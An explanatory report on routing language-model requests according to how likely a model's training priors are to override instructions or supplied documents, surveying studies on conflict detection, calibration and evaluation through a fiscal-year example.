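# Routing requests by expected conflict between instructions and a model's priors

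## What conflict with a model's prior means, and what a router would do about it

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, which gives it wide knowledge of language and facts. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses so that it does what users ask. Both stages shape how the model tends to respond. For example, it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and it will probably use bullet points when asked for advice. A model's *prior* is what it tends to answer or do because of its training, before it takes account of the instructions or documents in a request. The factual part of the prior is called *parametric knowledge* because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

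An instruction is any part of a request that tells the model what to do or how to read something. It may come from the user or from standing text that the company running the assistant places before every conversation. Most instructions agree with the prior or have nothing to do with it. A *conflict* occurs when the instruction, or a document that comes with the request, implies one answer and the prior implies another. *Context-following* means giving the answer that the instruction or document implies instead of the model's usual answer. A *router* is a component that chooses which model handles a request, usually before any model has written an answer. Routing by expected conflict means estimating, for each request, how likely a model is to follow its prior when it should not, and then leaving the request with that model, sending it to another model or handing it to a person.

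Suppose a company tells its finance assistant, in the system prompt, that the fiscal year starts in April, so "Q1" means April to June. The model's prior is that Q1 means January to March. When an employee asks for Q1 revenue, the assistant follows its prior and reports the total for January to March with no hint of doubt. The sum may be correct, but it covers the wrong months, and nothing in the answer shows this.

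Errors of this sort appear in *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026), which gave AI agents 500 questions about company figures and a financial database to look them up in. The best configuration got 46 wrong, 29 of them because it confused periods. Among non-US companies, accuracy was 95.8% where the fiscal year ended in December and 64.7% where it ended in March (the calendar in the example), though the second figure rests on only 17 questions. Kim and Huang blame undocumented labels. The database filed April 2022 to March 2023 under 2022, but agents looked under 2023. Nobody had told the agents this rule, so their prior filled a gap rather than displacing something in the request, as it would in a true conflict.

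Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, split a request into a context and a query. They define the model's parametric knowledge for a query as the answer it gives when it sees the query alone, and say a conflict exists when the context is incompatible with that answer. Conflict is therefore relative to a model, since another model with a different default answer may have no conflict on the same request. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the context or the model is right. In their motivating case, a library's maintainers retire a function after the model's training ends, so the prompt is correct and the weights are out of date, but the prompt could as easily be the one that is wrong.

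### Facts, conventions and habits

Researchers have studied factual priors the most. A typical test item states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, built about 66,000 such statements from 3,462 facts. For each model, they first dropped the facts it got wrong without the added context, because context cannot conflict with a prior the model does not have. They then measured the context-following rate, which is the share of answers that agree with the context among those that agree with either the context or the original fact.

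The fiscal year belongs to a second kind, conventions, meaning what a symbol or term usually stands for. The company uses "Q1" in its own way, but no fact is in dispute. The classic test item comes from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse. It redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The answer is 4, but the usual value of π gives 3. In over half of the model families of the time, the largest model did no better than chance. Newer models vary. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) ran 1,244 redefinition items from the same collection and found that GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. A plain instruction can shift a model far from a convention. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the instruction "letter means mouse" raised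 the probability of "letter" as the next word after "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%.

Habits are priors about what one normally does with a given kind of text. A model normally answers a multiple-choice question by picking the correct option, and it sometimes does so even when told to pick a wrong one. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, collects eight kinds of instruction that conflict with such habits, including requests for code without comments and advice without bullet points. It attributes these habits to the tidy, uniform style of human-written training examples, which models keep using even when a request forbids it.

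### Follow, resist or ask

In the April fiscal year example, the model should follow the instruction because a company is the authority on its own calendar. But following the context is not always right. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) opens with this case because both answers were faithful to the pages the system had retrieved, a joke in a forum and a satirical article. The system failed because it followed those pages, and the model's prior would have served the user better.

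Sometimes the task determines whether a model should answer from a passage or from its own knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the contradiction between the two fixed and asked for an answer from the passage only, an answer from the model's own knowledge, or both views side by side. Models sometimes relied on their own knowledge when told to use only the passage, and on the passage when told to use their own knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an absurd passage that contradicted it, and 33.7% with a plausible one. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that changing the instruction from "based only on the document" to "use your own knowledge" reduced the share of answers that followed the document from nearly 100% to between 6%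 and 71%, depending on the model.

Sometimes nothing in the request settles what the user means. If an employee pastes in a subsidiary's "Q1 results", for example, the subsidiary might not use the parent company's fiscal calendar, so the assistant should ask. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on stored notes about a user that contain contradictions that can't be resolved, and asking for clarification was the agents' main weak point. When the stakes are low, the assistant can instead state its assumption and continue. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, requires agents to follow a company's actual fiscal calendar, but if the task doesn't specify one, it accepts the calendar year as long as the agent states that assumption.

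Detecting a conflict is not enough to choose among these responses. Pham Van and Tran show why using Bayes' rule. When document and model disagree, the odds that the document is right rather than the model depend on how often each has been right in such disputes in this setting, multiplied by how much better the evidence fits the document being right than the model being right. If documents were right in six of ten past disputes and the model in three, the odds start at two to one. Measuring how far the document moves the model's answer leaves these odds unchanged, because a large shift shows that the two disagree but is just as large whichever is right. Their data fit this. With false documents in the prompt, the measured shift in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly alone and 0.367 on questions it could not.

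Fixed policies also fail, because their value depends on how often the documents are right. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, always following the document averages 0.90 per question where 95% of documents are right, and −0.40 where only 30% are. A company's statement about its own calendar is near the top of that scale of reliability and forum posts are somewhere lower, so a router has to distinguish between them.

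### The four stages, and the errors of the first

A system that routes by expected conflict first detects possible conflict by scoring each request, then calibrates the score into a probability that matches how often the failure happens. It uses that probability, along with the consequences of an error and of *deferral*, to decide where to send the request. Deferral means letting someone or something other than the first model settle the case. The same stages can also run after a model has given a first answer. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, call that arrangement a *cascade*: a smaller model answers, and a larger one takes over if the answer looks inadequate.

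The scores below are invented, for eight requests to the finance assistant.

| Request | Would the prior win, wrongly? | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| What was our Q1 revenue? | yes | 0.9 |
| What was our supplier's revenue in calendar Q1? | no | 0.8 |
| Draft the Q1 hiring plan, month by month | yes | 0.7 |
| What time is tomorrow's Q1 review? | no | 0.5 |
| How did we do in the first three months of the year? | yes | 0.4 |
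| What was revenue in May? | no | 0.3 |
| Translate this invoice | no | 0.2 |
| Fix the typo in this email | no | 0.1 |

A *threshold* is the score above which the system acts. At a threshold of 0.6, it flags three requests. The supplier question is a *false positive*, a needless alarm, because the usual meaning of Q1 is correct there. The question about the first three months is a *false negative*, a miss. It never mentions Q1, so a detector that relies on that word scores it low. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches this question but adds a second false positive, the question about the meeting time.

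AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Three positives and five negatives make fifteen pairs. The positive that scored 0.9 ranks above all five negatives, the one that scored 0.7 ranks above four, and the one that scored 0.4 ranks above three, so the AUROC is 12 out of 15, or 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

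A router with a good AUROC can still defer many requests unnecessarily, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. If 20 of 1,000 requests would go wrong, and a threshold catches 18 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 980, the router flags 116 requests. Fewer than one in six of those would have gone wrong.

It also matters what a detector counts as a positive. Some detectors look for any conflict, while others look for cases where the prior overrides the instruction. Every request in Wu and Xiao's redefinition items contains a conflict, so a perfect conflict detector would flag about 500 requests for each one that GPT-6-astra gets wrong, but fewer than three for each one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gets wrong. It would therefore be nearly useless with GPT-6-astra but rather valuable with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

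### Why confidence and difficulty are poor stand-ins

A router that measures only a model's uncertainty can miss conflict between the instructions and the model's priors. Uncertainty is the spread of the model's answers, so a model can answer "January to March" ten times out of ten even when the instructions call for a different answer. Moslem and Kelleher sort existing routing methods into six families, including one based on the model's uncertainty and another on the difficulty of the query, but none based on conflict with priors.

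Wu and Xiao measured how badly the shortcut can fail. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash about passages that use words in a special local sense, with the definition removed. The model got 44.2% of questions on redefined common words wrong, against 25.3% for invented words and 14.8% for words in their usual sense. Unfamiliarity cannot explain this order, because invented words are the rarest of the three. A familiar meaning misled the model more than the lack of one did. Of the model's 229 errors across the whole question set, 93 were identical in all ten repeat samples. On the redefined words, disagreement among the samples ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.56, and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

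These figures come from prompts without the definition, but the fiscal-year assistant is given the definition, which may make its confidence more useful. When Wu and Xiao gave Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, an explanation of the term drafted from the source, the AUROC of that confidence on the synthetic questions rose from 0.643 to 0.815. The gain is hard to interpret because the explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, but it suggests that confidence is least useful when nothing in the prompt could alert the model to a conflict.

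Other results still count against inferring conflict from a model's confidence. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), a small model misread "bug" in a software context with low entropy, meaning it put nearly all its probability on the wrong reading. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that four models answering biomedical questions became more certain when a correct document was added to a prompt containing an incorrect one, even though this introduced a contradiction. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), stated confidence varied more with how the instruction was framed than with what the model knew.

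Conflict is also distinct from difficulty. A hard proof may involve no conflict, while a request for the first digit of a redefined π is trivial but conflicts with the model's prior. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separate the two by design. They told Qwen3.5 models of several sizes to pick a wrong option, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on items the model had solved under the normal instruction, so inability does not explain the failures. On reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model still gave the correct option 95.7% of the time, and the largest 4.2%. On the ordinary sentiment task, accuracy was high and fairly flat across sizes, so a router that estimates difficulty would send a request for the opposite sentiment to the smallest and cheapest model.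 However, the small models were the most likely to report the true sentiment when told to report its opposite.

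## When the prior beats the instruction, and what predicts it

A router that acts before any model has answered can use only the request, the conversation so far, and the identity of the model that would receive them. Whether that is enough depends on how often priors override instructions, and on whether they do so more often in recognisable kinds of requests.

### Model size

The first systematic evidence suggested that the problem would grow as models did. *Inverse Scaling* reports on a public contest that offered prizes for tasks on which models do worse as they get more training. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and 11 won prizes. The organisers attributed the failures on four of the winning tasks to a "strong prior". One of the four was Redefine, the task in which π becomes 462. Another, Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the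 heart grow". A model fails if it gives "fonder", the proverb's usual ending, a higher probability than "heavy". Resisting Correction asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and a model fails if it gives the corrected word a higher probability. On a sample of items from each of these three tasks, people gave the intended answer every time.

On Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 did worse than any GPT-3 model. The organisers' explanation is that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, so the prompt is less able to override it. Training models to follow instructions didn't fix this. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two families trained this way.

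Later models mostly don't follow the trend. In Wu and Xiao's test, GPT-6-astra handled nearly all the Redefine items, though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not. The larger Qwen3.5 models that Farajidizaji and Raina tested usually complied more than the smaller ones. Size therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles conflict, and anyone building a router that sends hard cases to a bigger model has to check that particular model.

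Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate covers only items the model can solve. It is P(*b* = *y* | *a* = *y*), where *y* is the correct answer, *a* is the model's answer under the normal instruction and *b* is its answer under the conflicting one. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the smallest model could solve only 8.7%. It returned the original sum instead of its double on 60.7% of those but on only 14.8% of the full set, so a raw count would make it look misleadingly compliant. The main exception to the size trend is also on MultiArith, where the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, failed on 17.7% of the problems it could solve and the 9-billion model on 5.2%.

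Wording also mattered a great deal. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each instruction in three ways. When they asked the 9-billion-parameter model for the opposite sentiment of financial news sentences, its failure rate averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three phrasings. With a spread that wide, one phrasing must have almost always worked and another must have failed on more than 80% of sentences. Instructions with the same meaning can therefore have very different risks of failure, at least for mid-sized models, which were the most sensitive to wording.

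### Habits, and conversations that pull the wrong way

*Inverse IFEval* shows how much a model's success at following an instruction depends on the kind of instruction. It contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and other language models grade the answers. The table gives an example of each of its eight instruction types, with the English scores of two models from 2025.

| Type | Example | Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B |
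|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A sum with four options, all wrong | 30% | 66% |
| Intentional flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 84% | 68% |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 80% | 85% |
| Unusual formatting | Ten pieces of fitness advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 47% | 72% |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Ten easy questions, exactly five answered correctly | 90% | 33% |
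| Misleading resemblance to a classic problem | Two runners at different speeds finish a 400-metre path; how far did each run? | 62% | 63% |
| Instructions that change midway | Several questions withdrawn in turn, then a final one | 61% | 78% |
| Counterfactual passage | A text that credits H.G. Wells with a Sherlock Holmes novel | 85% | 76% |

The two models have similar totals, 67% and 65%, but their weak spots are almost opposite. A single conflict score for each request would hide this difference. A router could do better with a table of failure rates by model and type, since the type is usually plain from the text. Some of the eight types are not strictly conflicts. The flawed sum includes no instruction to reject all four options, and the withdrawn questions mainly test whether the model keeps track.

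Newer models will have changed these levels, but two other results are more likely to last. First, for models that answer without reasoning first, rank on IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, was a poor guide to performance on *Inverse IFEval*. One such version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but outside the top ten on *Inverse IFEval*. The reasoning version of the same model scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, compared with 40% and 43% for the version without reasoning. Second, failure was rarely certain. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. Because the same model may comply on the next try, a router should estimate the probability that the prior will override the instruction for each request.

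Earlier turns in a conversation can also make a model less likely to follow an instruction. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction such as answering every question with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU", and asked one more question. Averaged over all conversation lengths and all fixed-answer instructions, the share of answers that followed the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Three contrary turns were enough to reduce that share to half or less for seven of the 13 models. When the instruction called for full responses, such as translations or code in a certain language, the range was 4% to 70%.

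General ability hardly explained these differences. For fixed answers, neither GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, nor IFBench, a test of instruction following, correlated significantly with a model's result. For full responses, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of significance, but 13 models are too few to settle whether the two are related. Reasoning helped again, raising Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% on fixed answers, although the model sometimes reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning just before giving the wrong answer.

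The range of 1% to 99% doesn't estimate how often priors override instructions, because the instructions here competed with a pattern in the conversation, not with a prior. Priors affect the results through the content of the instruction. Models followed an instruction to reply "I love being helpful" 32% of the time when the conversation repeated "I hate being helpful", and 18% of the time when the two sentences were swapped. How well an instruction's content predicts compliance depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, which showed the largest effect, followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its training and 6% of the time when they went against it, while the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was one percentage point.

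### Facts and the documents that contradict them

Jeripity Venkata provides the most detailed evidence on which facts are hardest to override in a prompt. He made 9,970 calls to five models, most of them using a set of 450 questions, largely about who directed or wrote something. He split the questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question he wrote one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed.

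The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Same, least-viewed subjects | Same, most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 64% | 43% |

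A document alone nearly always overrode the prior, except in Llama. When the model had already committed to an answer in an earlier turn, the prior won far more often in four of the five models, mostly on well-known subjects. DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, since about a quarter of its answers after commitment gave neither name. The commitment had to be an actual earlier turn. When the user only wrote "You said" and quoted the answer in the same message, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false name 98% of the time.

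Jeripity Venkata used logistic regression to measure how popularity affects the odds that a model follows the document (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of page views is −0.391. This means that 2.7 times as many views cuts the odds by about a third, and ten times as many multiplies them by 0.41. If Claude follows the document 95% of the time for an obscure film (odds of 19 to 1), it would do so about 89% of the time for a film with ten times the views (7.7 to 1) and 76% of the time for one with a hundred times the views (3.1 to 1). The other models' coefficients lie between −0.376 and −0.503, and Gemini's is by far the least certain.

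Popularity may be a proxy for whether the model has an answer at all. Without a document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%. On obscure subjects the models were often guessing, so the slope mixes how firmly a model holds an answer with whether it has one. This matters for explaining the effect but less for routing, because a request is low-risk whether the model holds its answer weakly or has none. How often people edit the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough sign of how settled the facts are, did not improve the prediction.

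Changing the task's wording from "based only on the document" to "use your own knowledge" had the largest effect. Popularity still mattered under the second instruction, where Claude adopted 12% of the false names for the least-viewed subjects and none for the most-viewed.

Under the first instruction, all five models followed the document almost every time, but Sun and colleagues got a much less reassuring result with a similar instruction. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage absurdly contradicted the model's prior than when it agreed with it. Differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered the same way under several phrasings, so every item had a firm prior. Their questions also often required inference from a passage, whereas Jeripity Venkata put the answer in a single sentence. When Sun and colleagues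 asked models only to copy out the relevant sentence, the contradiction made almost no difference. Models thus follow a document almost every time when they can copy the answer from it, but it would be rash to expect the same when they have to reason from a premise that contradicts their prior. The fiscal-year assistant has to do that kind of reasoning, because it must turn "the year starts in April" into a set of months before it can look anything up.

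### Judges that overrule the answer key

Grading offers a cleaner test. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers against a reference answer, and because the job is only to check for agreement, the model is clearly wrong to resist. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a different name or term and asked 13 judges to mark answers that matched either the old reference or the new one. On a set of science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell to 36.2%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

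The judges could do the task, since their accuracy barely fell when the new reference matched the answer they would have given themselves. Their most common error was to reject an answer that matched the new reference, as if the task were to check whether the answer was true.

Judges' losses were larger on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, which fits the idea that repetition in training makes a prior firm. Losses were also larger when the replacement answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. This concerns the popularity of the answer in the instruction, whereas Jeripity Venkata measured the popularity of the question's subject. For most judges, random replacements caused larger losses than plausible ones, which is consistent with GPT-5.2's trouble with absurd passages.

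Training a model to reason seems to help against priors fairly consistently across these studies. The version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost 14 points, while the ordinary version lost 49. For GPT-4o, a blunter instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to think step by step raised the loss to 66 by giving it more room to reason its way back to the usual answer.

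An operator building a router needs labels showing which requests go wrong, and a language model is the cheapest source of them. But the judge model's priors can also distort its labels. If the finance assistant correctly reports Q1 as April to June and the judge's prior is that Q1 ends in March, the judge may mark the correct answer as a failure.

### What a router could observe

Earlier commitment is the easiest of these predictors to observe. The conversation log shows whether the assistant has already answered the same question and whether its recent turns have drifted from a standing instruction, so neither check needs access to the model's internals. But the signal is useless on the first turn, and it would have added almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

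Popularity takes more work to measure because the router must first identify the subject of the request and then look up its page views, which are public. Based on the rates for the three popularity groups, a detector that ranked Jeripity Venkata's questions by group alone would spot answers that resist the document after commitment with an AUROC of about 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.69 for GPT-5.5 and 0.54 for Gemini. That is useful but modest, and the estimate comes from the same questions that revealed the pattern, in a sample that gave famous and obscure subjects equal weight. It also applies only to facts about things that have pages. Page views can't measure how strongly a model favors the conventional meaning of "Q1" or its habit of using bullet points. Word frequency might work instead. Wu and Xiao's finding that redefined common words misled a model more than invented ones suggests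 this, but it compares groups of words and doesn't test a detector.

A router can see how a task is worded. A phrase such as "using only the attached report" determines which answer would count as a failure, which popularity can't do, and also affects how likely that failure is. The router can identify the failing answer fairly safely from the request, but its likelihood is harder to predict. Results for Qwen3.5 changed so much between phrasings of the same instruction that an operator would need to test the sentences that actually appear in its prompts. The router can also see whether the task is to copy or to infer, which is probably an underrated signal.

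In nearly every study, the strongest predictor is which model will answer and whether it reasons first, which is information the router always has. This helps in choosing between models or deciding whether conflict is worth detecting at all. But the model's name is the same for every request it receives, so the router can't use it to predict which of those requests will fail.

### From false documents to real instructions

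Most of the figures on factual conflicts come from tests that use false documents. A model that rejects a false sentence about a famous film is arguably behaving correctly, and the phrase "New source disagrees" doesn't require it to accept the sentence. Jeripity Venkata treats near-total compliance as a weakness because it leaves models open to misinformation. A company's statement about its own calendar is different. A developer could train a model to resist false claims about films but accept what a company says about its calendar, and the model's score on false documents would then reveal little about how it handles the company's conventions.

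The rates may not transfer even between documents. Jeripity Venkata cites work showing that results from synthetic conflicts do not reliably hold for real retrieved text, and Sun and colleagues cite a study by Kortukov and colleagues (2024) in which models updated more readily on realistic documents than synthetic tests had suggested. Tests built on legitimate instructions avoid the problem of false documents, but they are also artificial. *Inverse IFEval* does not claim that anyone needs exactly five wrong answers out of ten, for example, and compares its questions to IQ test questions.

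The direction of the effects seems more reliable than their size. Models resist contradiction more on firmly learned facts, both when the user offers a doubtful source and when a model acting as a judge is clearly instructed to use the reference. They resist little on fast-changing facts, which is encouraging for ordinary updates, such as a new chief executive, where the document is right and the model is out of date. For conventions like the fiscal year, the closest evidence is Redefine, where the answer depends almost entirely on the model.

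An operator could answer the question for its own assistant by using Farajidizaji and Raina's design: run a few hundred real requests with and without the instruction, then compute the same failure rate. Given the judges' results, people would have to check at least a sample of the grading.

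## Detecting conflict by comparing answers

The same with-and-without comparison can also detect conflict on a single live request. The system asks the model the question twice, once with the instruction and once without it. If the fiscal-year assistant answers "January to March" without the instruction and "April to June" with it, the instruction has overridden the prior, so the two must conflict. The method needs only the model's outputs and, in this simplest form, one extra call.

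Single answers hide how close the decision was, so most versions compare probabilities. Suppose that without the instruction the assistant puts 0.9 on January to March and 0.1 on April to June, and that with it the figures are 0.3 and 0.7. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two such distributions, P and Q, are. It compares each with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)]

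The sum runs over the possible answers x, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here M is (0.6, 0.4). The first KL term is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.326. The second is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4), or 0.265. Their average is about 0.30 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

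### When the prior wins completely

If the assistant ignores the instruction, its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 both times, M has the same values, and the divergence is zero. The divergence would also be zero for a company whose fiscal year does start in January.

| Case | P(January to March) without instruction | With instruction | Divergence (bits) | Probability on answers the instruction rules out |
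|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fully followed | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.76 | 0.0 |
| Instruction mostly followed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Prior wins | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No conflict: the year starts in January | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The divergence between answers is highest when the model follows the instruction and lowest when it follows its prior instead, so it would mislead a router meant to catch the second kind of request. It detects conflicts in which the instruction at least partly overrides the prior.

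Repairs that use the same comparison miss the same cases. Contrastive decoding, for instance, generates each word by boosting whatever the context has already made more likely, so it has nothing to boost when the context has had no such effect.

The last column of the table separates the two zeros, but filling it in requires knowing what the instruction implies, and comparing the model's two answers cannot provide that information.

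### Measures of movement, with and without a target

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures of how much context changes a model's answer. The *persuasion score* of a context is the KL divergence of the answer distribution with the context from the one without it. In the fiscal-year example it is 1.03 nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms). The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts, so it measures how easily context changes the model's answer to that question.

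They tested both on Pythia, a family of small open models, with questions on 122 topics about real and invented entities. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 topics with open-ended questions, which agrees with the later findings on popularity. But persuasion scores were only loosely related to whether the model adopted the context's answer. Contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores for 59% of topics on open questions and 34% on yes-or-no questions.

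A persuasion score of zero means the context changed nothing, so the score has the same flaw as the divergence. It can also be near zero even when the context changes the answer, because Du and colleagues approximated the answer by its first token (a word or part of one), and two different answers may both begin "Our Q1 revenue was".

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds a target answer that the user specifies. Its *targeted persuasion score* is the model's distance from the target without the context, minus its distance with the context. In the simplest version, the distance is the probability that the model assigns to anything other than the target. With April to June as the target, the distance falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the score is 0.6. The score is still zero when the model keeps to its prior, but a router needs only the distance that remains after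 the model has read the instruction, which is the last column of the table.

One of their experiments is close to the fiscal-year case because the context was a legitimate definition. They asked Qwen-2.5-7B to place sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with and without the detailed definitions from an earlier study. The definitions moved the labels towards the experts' by an average of 0.011 of the scale's length on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones. On social issues, the model's typical error against the experts' labels only fell from 0.99 to 0.88 points on the five-point scale, so at least there, the shift wasn't small because the model already agreed with the definitions. The size of the shift alone could not have ruled that out.

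In live use there are no expert labels, so a model or a person has to work out which answer the instruction implies. If the same model does this, its prior may override the instruction here too. The risk is probably lower when the question is narrow ("Which months does this company call Q1?"), since models depart from a text less when they only have to extract something from it. For a standing instruction, a person could also write down the implied answer once.

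### Which side is more confident

A method that takes less compute is to guess which answer is right from how confident the model is in each. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals for telling cases where the document was right and the prior wrong from the reverse. Checking whether the top answer changed was barely better than chance, and checking whether the divergence exceeded 0.5 was somewhat better. Checking whether the model was more confident with the document than without it was more accurate than either.

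They used this last signal to decide, word by word, whether to push the model towards the document or back towards its prior. On questions where Llama3-8B knew the answer and the document was wrong, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 33.3%. But accuracy fell in some ordinary settings. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with correct documents, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 60.4% to 48.4%.

The fiscal-year example shows how such a gate can go wrong. The assistant's top probability is 0.9 without the instruction and 0.7 with it, so the gate favors the prior. It then mixes the two distributions, with a weight set by the divergence. If each answer counts as a single word, January to March ends up with just over half the probability and displaces the right answer, which had a probability of 0.7 before the mixing.

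Comparing confidence can also err in the other direction, by favoring the document too often. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded whether models were right with and without a document on about 69,000 question-document pairs. One baseline picked whichever answer had the higher token probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B on one of the five datasets, it was right 92.7% of the time when only the document-based answer was correct, but 34.7% when only the model's own answer was. Their own method judges each answer separately, which allows for the case where both are wrong and a router should send the request elsewhere. It uses the model's internal activations, so it belongs with the probes in the next section.

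### Context-Driven Decomposition

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, get the implied answer by asking for it. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition, is a single prompt with five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the model's own answer.
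3. Compare the two and decide whether they conflict.
4. If they do, isolate the premise responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most factually reliable answer.

For the fiscal-year assistant, step 1 would supply the "April to June" that the divergence lacks. Step 2 is less reliable because the model has already read the context when it states its own answer, so that answer may have shifted toward the context. Pham Van and Tran measured this effect on questions that Qwen3.5-35B answered correctly alone. When the model saw a wrong context and was free to use its own knowledge, it was right only 8.2% of the time. It was right 67.0% of the time when it first wrote notes on what it knew about each fact in the context and a further system weighed those notes.

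Chen and colleagues paired each of 2,250 questions with its original document and a version that Gemini-2.5-Flash had altered in one of four ways. The same model then answered the questions, and the table shows its accuracy on the altered documents.

| Alteration | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that warns of conflict | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapped | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
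| Time shifted | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

Two-thirds of the average gain comes from telling the model to prefer well-established facts when the document contradicts them. The five steps add a clear benefit only for swapped names and contradictions. They add almost no benefit for shifted times, perhaps the type closest to an unusual fiscal calendar.

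On unaltered documents, the five-step procedure reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. This loss is larger than the gain on altered documents, so applying the procedure to every document would raise overall accuracy only if more than 54% of them were altered, a much higher share than most assistants face.

The ablations, which removed one part at a time, suggest that the comparison matters. The average fell to 66.0% without step 3 and to 65.1% without step 4. A sham prompt with five empty steps, such as restating the question, reached only 40.1%, although badly formatted answers may explain some of that drop.

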